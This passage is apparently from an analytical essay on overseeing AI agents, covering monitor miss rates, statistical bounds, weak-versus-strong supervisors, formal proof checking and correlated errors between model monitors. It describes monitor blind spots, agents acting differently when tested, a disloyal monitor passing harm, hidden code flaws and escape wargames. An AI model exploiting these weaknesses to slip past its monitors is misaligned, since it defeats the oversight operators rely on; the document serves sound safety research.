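The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many harmful actions. Anthropic accepts this because the first stage alone would interrupt the agent on one in twelve ordinary actions.

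A false alarm usually leads to one retry, in which the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. This cap limits but doesn't remove the problem that Wan and colleagues found with repeated attempts. If the agent made three equally harmful attempts and the monitor's errors were independent, a miss rate of 17% per attempt would give a 43% chance that at least one got through.

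The 17% is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

A set of tests with many unclear permissions should therefore produce a higher miss rate, and the stress test in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* did. Its 128 scenarios varied how specific the user's request was and how much damage the action could do. Auto mode missed 81% of the harmful actions, and the monitor missed 70% of those that reached it. Another Claude model labelled which actions were harmful, with some human checking, and a stricter reading of what the user had permitted would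 raise the miss rate. Even so, the difference between 17% and 70% is far too large to be due to chance, so a miss rate should be read as a result for a monitor on a particular set of cases.

Operators also have to consider what the monitor replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands during a coding task. When the researchers replaced the text of a command with a clearly dangerous one, the testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a monitor without a proof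 must be worse than a person.

### What a test without misses shows

Suppose that testers give a monitor *n* harmful actions and it flags them all. Its miss rate may still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. If the true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The upper 95% confidence bound is therefore about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 trials with no misses. A monitor that missed more than 1% of such actions would have had less than about a 5% chance of completing those trials without a miss.

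Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients. If no events occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound on their rate is about 3/n. Establishing a miss rate below 0.01% would therefore take 30,000 harmful test actions without a miss. If Anthropic's monitor had caught all 52 real cases, the upper bound on its miss rate would still have been about 6%.

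*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several upper bounds like this one compounds their pessimism. Suppose operators saw no harmful attempts in 3,000 sessions, which gives a bound of 0.1%, and multiplied this by a 1% bound on the miss rate. The result would be more pessimistic than a 95% bound, because both rates would be set as high as the tests allow. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the test results with whatever else is known about the risk, and carrying the full range of uncertainty into later decisions. For a monitor, that other knowledge could include its known weakness with unclear permissions.

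The bound applies only if the trials are independent, which depends on how the testers chose their cases. If testers write 30 scenarios and make ten variants of each, and the monitor treats all variants of a scenario alike, the 300 trials provide only 30 independent ones, and the bound is 10%.

The test cases must also resemble the harmful actions that the monitor will encounter. Nobody has a random sample of those actions, because real cases are rare and artificial ones depend on what their makers thought of. People also can't easily predict which cases will be hard to detect. Anthropic's artificial leaks often involved concealment, but its monitor missed a smaller share of them than of the real cases, in which the agent was merely overeager.

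Anthropic also paid Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the monitor with artificial cases. Anthropic then improved the monitor, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The new version also caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed in a set Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement was not limited to the examples Anthropic had worked from. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

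The rule was designed for patients, whose risk of a complication doesn't depend on whether anybody is counting. A monitored model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. It might do nothing harmful, or only harmful things that are easy to recognise. In the second case, the monitor could flag all 300 harmful actions in the test and still miss most of those in real use. Increasing *n* to 30,000 would not help, because it would only measure the same test behaviour more precisely. Simplex avoids this problem because its proof covers every command the advanced controller could give, whereas an error rate covers only commands like those already observed.

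### A hundred reviews for a million actions

Even accurate error rates don't determine which of two monitors is better. Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and people have time to review 100 actions. Monitor A detects 90% of harmful actions and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Monitor B detects only 50%, but its false-alarm rate is 0.01%.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
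| Harmful actions flagged | 9 | 5 |
| Harmless actions flagged | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| All flags | about 10,009 | about 105 |
| Harmful actions among 100 randomly chosen flags, on average | 0.09 | 4.8 |

The last row is the number of reviews times the share of flags that are harmful. For monitor A, this is 100 × 9/10,009, so its reviewers would find one harmful action in about every 11 million actions. Monitor B misses half of the harmful actions, but its reviewers would still find nearly five in every million actions. Harmless actions are so common that even a 1% false-alarm rate makes nearly all of A's flags false.

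The comparison changes if the software blocks every flagged action without asking anyone. Monitor A then stops nine harmful actions and monitor B stops five. Monitor A also makes about 10,000 unnecessary blocks, which may be acceptable if the agent can usually find another way, but not if each block stops a payment or wakes an engineer.

Real alert volumes can be closer to monitor B's. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's internal monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by deliberate tests. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 sessions, few enough for a team to read.

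The example assumes that people review flags at random. They shouldn't if the monitor gives each action a score, because they can start with the 100 most suspicious actions. Monitor A might then do as well as B or better. A and B could even be the same monitor with different thresholds, in which case reviewing the 100 highest-scoring actions would give nearly the same result with either threshold.

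Ranking helps only if the harmful actions score higher than most of the false alarms. If six of the nine harmful actions A flags are among its top 100 scores, reviewers will find six. If the nine are spread evenly through the 10,009 flags, ranking is no better than chance, and if they all score just above the threshold, reviewers will find none. The monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate at one threshold don't show which case applies. Operators need the detection rate at the number of flags their reviewers can handle, which in this example means a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%.

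That rate is hard to measure. In a test with 10,000 harmless actions, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would raise one false alarm on average. If it raised none, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of 0.03%, or 300 false alarms per million actions, three times as many as the reviewers can read. Operators can easily collect more harmless actions, since nearly everything an agent does is harmless, but they can't easily collect more harmful ones.

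The example also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action they read. If they caught only 13.6% of those actions, as Anthropic's testers did, monitor B's 4.8 would fall to about 0.65. A specialist with time to investigate should do much better than those testers, who were trying to finish a coding task.

Reviewing flags, ranked or not, reveals nothing about the harmful actions that the monitor let through. Monitor B lets through five among nearly a million others. If people spent all 100 reviews on a random sample of unflagged actions, only about one such sample in 2,000 would include any of the five. Operators therefore need another source of known harmful actions. They can plant artificial ones, although the result applies only to actions like those they planted. They can also use reports from people who noticed something wrong. OpenAI says that its monitor had flagged every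 interaction that employees reported separately. This is useful evidence because the reports didn't depend on the monitor, but it covers only misbehaviour visible enough for an employee to notice.

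## Can a weaker system check a more capable one?

A more capable monitor should miss less, but operators who trust a monitor because its capability is limited will trust it less with each upgrade.

A monitor's ability to deceive its operators depends on its absolute capability, while its ability to understand an agent's work depends on the capability gap, meaning how much more capable the agent is at the task. If a company keeps the same monitor for years, the monitor stays as trustworthy as it was, but the agents get further ahead of it. If the company upgrades both together, the gap stays the same, but at some point the monitor becomes capable enough to deceive people, and the company needs another reason to trust it.

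Suppose a weak monitor detects 50% of harmful actions and a strong one detects 90%. The operators think there is a 10% chance that the strong monitor is secretly working against them, in which case it lets every harmful action through. Its expected detection rate is therefore 0.9 × 90% = 81%, and it beats the weak monitor on average unless that chance is above 44%. However, its actual detection rate is either 90% or zero, and the operators can't tell which from its records.

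They could run both monitors and act when either one flags something. They would then detect at least 90% of harmful actions if the strong monitor is loyal and 50% if it isn't, but they would also get false alarms from both. In the worst case, they would detect only what the weak monitor can detect by itself, so it matters a good deal how well a weak monitor can do.

### Eight disturbances and two responses

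The classic argument against weak supervisors comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, discusses the law of requisite variety, which limits how steady a regulator with only a few responses can keep a system. Here is an invented example with eight disturbances, two responses (X and Y), and outcomes labelled *a* to *h*.

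| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome if the regulator chooses X | **a** | **b** | **c** | **d** | e | f | g | h |
| Outcome if the regulator chooses Y | e | f | g | h | **a** | **b** | **c** | **d** |

The regulator observes the disturbance and then chooses X or Y. The choices in bold produce only four outcomes. No strategy can produce fewer, in this table or any other of this size where no outcome appears more than once in the same row. Each outcome then appears at most once for X and once for Y, so it can cover at most two disturbances, and eight disturbances need at least 8/2 = 4 outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, the regulator would need eight responses.

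On a logarithmic scale, the division becomes a subtraction. If *V* is the variety of a set in bits (the base-2 logarithm of its size), *D* the disturbances, *R* the responses and *E* the outcomes, then

*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*),

or 3 − 1 = 2 bits in the example.

A monitor seems to be at a disadvantage because a capable agent can do harm in more ways than anyone can list, while the monitor can only pass, flag or block the agent's actions.

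But the table assumes that two different disturbances never lead to the same outcome when the regulator responds to them in the same way, and this is often false. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* therefore subtracts another term for buffering, which is whatever absorbs disturbances without the regulator choosing a response. Its example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet copes with a complicated environment of food and poisons. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, goes further and calls the law "a limited tautology" that engineers shouldn't treat as an empirical truth.

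Blocking breaks the assumption too. If a monitor blocks a thousand different commands, the result is the same each time because none of them runs. In the table, blocking would put the same letter in all eight columns of the second row, so the regulator could hold the outcome constant by always choosing Y. The braking module likewise needs only two options to deal with any driver.

A regulator also has to know which response to select, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* states as a separate requirement. This is the harder requirement for a monitor, because a weak one has enough responses but may not be able to distinguish commands well enough to choose the right response. If it can't tell two commands apart, it has to treat them alike, even if one repairs a program and the other damages it.

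### Does a good regulator need a model of the system?

A second result from cybernetics seems to strengthen the objection. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) presents a theorem about regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple". If the theorem proved what the title suggests, a good monitor would have to contain a model of the agent it reviews, and it is hard to see how a much weaker system could contain one.

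In their setup, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. The best regulators make the outcome vary as little as possible. Sometimes two responses to the same state lead to equally good outcomes, so a regulator could alternate between them and do just as well, but the simplest regulator always picks the same one. The regulators that are both best and simplest therefore have exactly one response for each state.

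In the theorem, "model" means only this mapping from states to responses, which can merge any number of states. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 °C and off above it has a model of the room in this sense, but the model has only two states and contains nothing about walls, windows or weather.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem doesn't cover every good regulator even in this sense, since it leaves out the unnecessarily complex ones. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who objects to the word "model". Wentworth writes that the claim is "simply false" if making a model has its usual meaning of reconstructing a system's structure from information about it.

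Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement. They start with a set of good states, such as those in which a room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. They call a regulator good if, from some starting conditions, the regulator and its environment together stay within the good states forever. The set of these starting conditions is much the same idea as the recoverable set in Simplex. They show that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as it senses new things.

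However, these beliefs may be trivial. Suppose doing nothing is safe and a gate blocks every command. An observer can describe the gate as believing that the system is in some safe state, and nothing the gate observes will ever change that belief. So even the repaired theorem doesn't imply that a monitor has to understand the agent. The gate needs a better model only if its operators want it to let some commands through.

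### Refusing whatever looks unfamiliar

A weak supervisor can recognise some harmless actions and refuse everything else, rather than trying to recognise every harmful action. It then needs a model of only the actions it permits. Its operators can keep that model simple, because the supervisor doesn't need to understand every action a more capable agent could think of.

A monitor that refuses every action it doesn't understand also refuses harmless ones. Suppose that a task takes 20 harmless steps and that the monitor recognises each one with the same probability, independently of the others. If it recognises 99% of steps, 82% of tasks finish without a refusal. At 95%, only 36% do, and at 80%, about 1% do. The problem gets worse as agents improve, because a more capable agent finds more solutions that are unfamiliar to its monitor, and those solutions are a large part of the reason to use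 the better agent.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives operators a protocol with formal guarantees for controlling this trade-off more carefully during deployment. It combines methods for making agents act cautiously with conformal methods, which use past cases to set a threshold that keeps the error rate on similar new cases below a chosen level. Like a measured miss rate, these guarantees may not hold for a new agent.

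A monitor could also send unfamiliar actions to a person, but people have limits too. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as requests pile up and starts approving them without proper thought. Harmful actions get through if the monitor sends too few requests, or so many that the reviewer tires. The safest rate is therefore somewhere in between, and sending everything is strictly worse. This result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, not from observing real ones. Still, the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, roughly as the model assumes.

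Refusing unfamiliar actions also doesn't stop harmful ones that look ordinary, such as an edit that introduces a security flaw. To catch the flaw, the monitor has to check the edit itself.

### Checking a product without computing it

Checking a piece of work can be far easier than producing it. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check, and Sha's verified component needed only one pass through a list to confirm that the fast program had sorted it. The advantage is easy to calculate for matrix multiplication.

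Suppose an untrusted program claims that *C* is the product of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, *A* and *B*. Recomputing the product by the standard method takes a billion multiplications. In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster test. The checker makes a vector *r* by flipping a coin to set each entry to 0 or 1. It then computes *Br*, multiplies *A* by the result to get *A(Br)*, and compares this with *Cr*. If *C* is correct, the two are always equal, so a difference means *C* is wrong.

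For a small example, take

*A* = (1 2; 3 4), *B* = (5 6; 7 8) and *C* = (19 22; 43 51),

where a semicolon starts a new row. The last entry of *C* should be 50. There are four possible vectors:

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

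A random vector finds this error half the time, and it finds an error in any wrong matrix, whatever its size, at least half the time. To see why, let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has a non-zero entry, say in row *i* and column *j*. Once coin flips have set every entry of *r* except the *j*th, changing that last entry from 0 to 1 changes the *i*th entry of *Dr*, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. The last coin flip therefore has at least a 50% chance of revealing the error.

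After 20 independent trials, the chance of missing an error is at most

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or less than one in a million. Each trial takes three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, or about 3 million ordinary multiplications, so 20 trials take about 60 million. That is roughly a seventeenth of the work of computing the product.

Unlike a monitor's miss rate, this bound holds for the hardest possible error, so nobody needs a sample of typical errors to estimate it. It also holds whatever the program's abilities or intentions, as long as the program hands over *C* before the checker flips its coins. A program that makes 1,000 attempts, each checked with new coins, has at most about a 0.1% chance of getting a wrong answer through, and ten extra trials per attempt bring this back below one in a million. Asking a language-model monitor the same question 20 times doesn't help nearly as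 much, because a monitor that misunderstands an action will probably misunderstand it every time.

### Proofs that no person wrote

Mathematics now has a case with a much larger capability gap. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on open problems, as described in its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of the proofs were in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. The release covered 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate.

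*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. People used to write such proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, and no person will ever read it.

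Lean's small kernel can check proofs written by a model even though it has no mathematical insight and couldn't have found them itself. It can do this because the model has to write down every step, and the kernel checks each one against fixed rules. The kernel doesn't have to be perfect, and it has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) notes that people can export a proof and check it with independent programs. These checks make it less likely that such a bug goes unnoticed.

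The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a project for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers if *n* is 3 or more. An obvious way to write it in Lean is to let *a*, *b* and *c* be natural numbers. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

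That mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally added the condition that *a* is at least as large as *c*, the statement would be trivially true, because *aⁿ* alone would be at least *cⁿ*. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and a careless reader might think it had confirmed Fermat's Last Theorem.

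Xena found a milder version of this problem in OpenAI's release. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but anyone who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "Lean has checked the main result" would have been wrong about those papers.

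Comparing statements is usually easy for a mathematician who knows Lean. It is harder for another recent project, in which the AI company Axiom had its system formally prove the classification of finite simple groups. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them AI-generated, and Xena reports no one who claimed to have checked them carefully. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that a proof exists, since wrong ones would probably have made the theorem false. The checker removes nearly all the work of reading the proof, but people still have to read the statement.

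### Why most agent work has no certificate

Some software can come with the same kind of certificate. De Moura describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and then proved the new code correct for every possible input. Compression suits this approach because its main requirement, that decompressing a compressed file should give back the original, is short and exact.

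Most tasks people give agents have no requirement like that. "Make the sign-up page less confusing" has no formal version, and writing one might take longer than doing the work. Other tasks depend on facts outside the computer, such as whether a supplier will deliver on time.

| Task | What a weaker checker can do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two matrices | Test the answer with random vectors | A chance of error that the checker can make as small as it likes |
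| Prove a theorem | Check every step | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Convert a compression library | Check a proof that the code meets its specification | Whether the specification covers everything that matters |
| Repair a failing test | Run the operators' own copy of the test | Whether the repair broke something that no test covers |
| Recommend a supplier | Look up the prices and references | Whether the recommendation is good |

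The checks further down the table cover less and less of what people care about. Checking work may even be harder than producing it. An agent that wants to weaken a program needs to introduce only one flaw, while a reviewer has to rule out every flaw that could matter. A review that finds no flaws is some evidence that there are none, but it establishes much less than Lean's kernel does when it accepts a proof.

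Operators can sometimes move a task up the table by asking for more than the finished work. For example, they could require an agent to list every file it changed and explain why each change was necessary, then use ordinary code to confirm that the list is complete. The monitor would still have to judge the explanations, but its job would be smaller and better defined.

### What happens as the gap grows

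For work without a certificate, researchers have to measure how well weaker models can check it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic attempt in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their evaluators. They matched language models of different strengths against each other in games where a "Guard" tries to prevent or detect what a "Houdini" is trying to do.

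They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the chance that a Guard with rating *E*_G beats a Houdini with rating *E*_H is

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

Each model had one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. A Guard has a 50% chance of winning against a Houdini with the same rating, and about a 9% chance if it is rated 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models.

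They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three phases. Below some level of ability, a model can't really play. Above it, skill rises steadily with ability until there is nothing left to learn, and then it levels off. They first tested this on a simple counting game, in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 or 16 can force a win. The models showed all three phases, with skill levelling off once a model had found this winning strategy.

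The other four games were closer to real oversight:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who improves with general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players have to find the secret opponent among them | Both, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge has to decide which of two debaters is right | Guards only | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer has to notice a hidden flaw in a program | Both, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
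| Wargames | A monitor has to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Guards only | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest estimated success rate at this gap, 51.7%, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, so the weaker judge would do barely better than chance. In the other three games, a Guard who acted at random would almost never win.

Engels and colleagues calculated these percentages from straight lines fitted to the ratings, assuming that the lines continue. That assumption matters a lot for Backdoor Code. In the games that the models actually played, even the strongest Houdinis hardly did better than 50% against the weakest Guards, so an estimate of 10% for the Guard is far more pessimistic than the match results. The more able Houdinis did better because they more often produced a flawed program that worked at all, not because they hid flaws better. This advantage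 should level off once every model can reliably produce such programs.

The percentages allow for nested oversight as well as a single weak Guard facing a strong Houdini. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. For each game, Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best chance of success.

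Nesting can help a lot when a game favours the Guard. Suppose the Houdini is 1,000 points ahead in general ability, but the game gives a Guard a 600-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability, and every point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. In a single step, the Guard is effectively 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. With five steps of 200 points each, every Guard is effectively 400 points ahead and wins 91% of the time. All five must win, which has a probability of 0.91⁵, or about 62%. When a game favours the Houdini, extra steps mostly add opportunities to fail, and a single step appears to be best.

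The calculation assumes that a model successfully overseen at one step is fit to oversee the next model. A company that relied on this would trust its later monitors because earlier ones had overseen them. If a model deceived its monitor at the second step, it would become the monitor at the third, and the remaining steps would rely on a false assumption.

Even a high success rate may not be enough if a company has to repeat the process for each new generation of models. Engels and colleagues give a formula for how long control would last if each round had the same independent probability of failure and any failure were permanent. At a 10% risk per round, the chance of having had no failures falls below one half after seven rounds, and at 1%, after 69. For comparison, they note that the United States requires nuclear reactors to keep the frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 per year.

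Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simplified. The Houdinis behaved badly because they were prompted to. The hidden flaws were often obvious to people, and real attacks can extend over many files. In the wargames, a third model decided whether the AI had escaped. The experiments also included models such as GPT-4o, which are far behind those of late 2026. The exact percentages therefore shouldn't be given much weight. The more useful result is that the effect of a capability gap varies from task to task, so operators should look for forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the supervisor more than the supervised model.

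Other work also suggests that there is no single capability gap at which oversight fails. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), an earlier study found that weak models can judge strong ones in some conditions, but that this fails when the gap gets too large. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), an ordinary model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash watched conversations in which another model tried to manipulate its listener, and this significantly reduced how often the manipulation succeeded. The warden saw only the conversation, not the other model's private reasoning.

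The agents themselves are changing too, and AISI reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### A 20-line program against nine language models

A simple program can sometimes monitor better than a more capable language model. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) compares nine language-model monitors with the best result achievable from the same evidence. In the easiest version of the task, a leak showed up as a plain mismatch between types of data, which a program of about 20 lines could detect every time. The language models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%, where guessing would give 50%.

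More capable models didn't clearly do better, although a sample of nine models can rule out only a strong relationship. When the researchers told the models what to compare, their accuracy rose to between 99.7% and 100%. The models could already make the comparison, but they didn't identify it as the right one without being told.

For a task like this, operators would gain more from learning what distinguishes a leak than from upgrading the monitor. Once they know, they can use the 20-line program instead of a language model. It does that check perfectly, and as with the braking module, they have no reason to worry about its loyalty. But it detects only the leaks that somebody thought to describe, and a more capable agent may find other ways to leak.

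## Do the monitor and the monitored model make the same mistakes?

All nine language models in *The Oversight Gap* had trouble with the same simple mismatch, so a company that used one of them as a monitor and another as a backup would probably have gained little. Engineers call this common-cause failure, where separate components fail together because of something they share, such as a design, a specification or training data. For example, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate.

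Isolating the monitor from the agent doesn't prevent common-cause failure. Suppose both models learned from the same text that an insecure way of storing passwords is normal. The agent uses it without bad intent, and the monitor approves it, even if they run on separate machines.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. The system's predicted reliability depends on the versions failing independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the project with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs and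 compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight versions failed together on two of the inputs. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

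Some of the shared faults were misunderstandings of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases, though the specification hadn't misled them.

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment used a casual process and too little testing. In *Software Fault Tolerance* (1990), Avizienis describes a stricter process, with diversity requirements and rules to isolate the teams. His group had also removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting them, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

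In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence. They also pointed to a NASA study of 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reached the same conclusion and in which one of the critics had taken part.

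The evidence against independent failures is strong. *Reasoning about the Reliability* explains that engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of two channels, although the second channel may still bring considerable benefits.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 tests.

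| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. The programs had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. This mistake appeared in programs written by different models and in different languages.

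Majority voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very poor program caused more than half of all the failures, and any two good programs can outvote it. At the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 to 419, because voting can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share.

### How much a second reviewer adds

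Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *p* of harmful actions. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The share of harmful actions that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If each misses 10% and the correlation is 0.5, they jointly miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

| Correlation | Both miss | Share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches |
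|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Correlation matters even more when the reviewers are good. Two reviewers that each miss 1% would jointly miss 0.01% if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.5, they would jointly miss about 0.5%, 50 times as much.

Reviewers' errors can be this strongly correlated without any shared training. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Suppose one harmful action in ten is hard to recognise, and each reviewer misses 73% of the hard ones and 3% of the others. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if the reviewers come from different companies and their errors are otherwise independent, both miss the same 5.4% of harmful actions, almost the same as with a correlation of 0.5.

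Testing can't easily establish independence either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs. Monitors have a milder version of this problem. If two monitors each flag all of 300 harmful test actions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on each monitor's miss rate, and the same bound on the rate at which both miss the same action. Multiplying the individual bounds to get 0.01% would require assuming independence.

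### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random choice would give 33% and 13%.

These percentages can't replace *ρ* in the formula, because they measure how similar the wrong answers are and not how often both models are wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA, which compares the agreement between two models with what their accuracy alone would produce:

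(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on 1%, so the expected agreement is 65%. If they actually agree on 79%, CAPA is 0.14/0.35 = 0.4. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

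Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies developed them. But both rely mainly on multiple-choice questions, which are quite unlike an agent's actions, and on models that are well out of date.

Newer work finds strong correlations in other tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

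9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some items were ambiguous even to people, but the nine models were also worth only about two independent votes on a task with definite answers. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between models from three developers, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

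The correlation on one task may be a poor predictor of the correlation on another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, but a Claude model and a Gemini model were the most correlated pair in Kohli's panel, at 0.60. Operators therefore need to measure the overlap on the kinds of actions their own monitors review.

Operators can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes a test that gives two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. Operators could ask two monitors whether the user approved an action, and separately whether the agent took it without approval.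 The test can't detect a shared error when both monitors are consistently wrong, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one.

### Blind spots, favouritism and convergence

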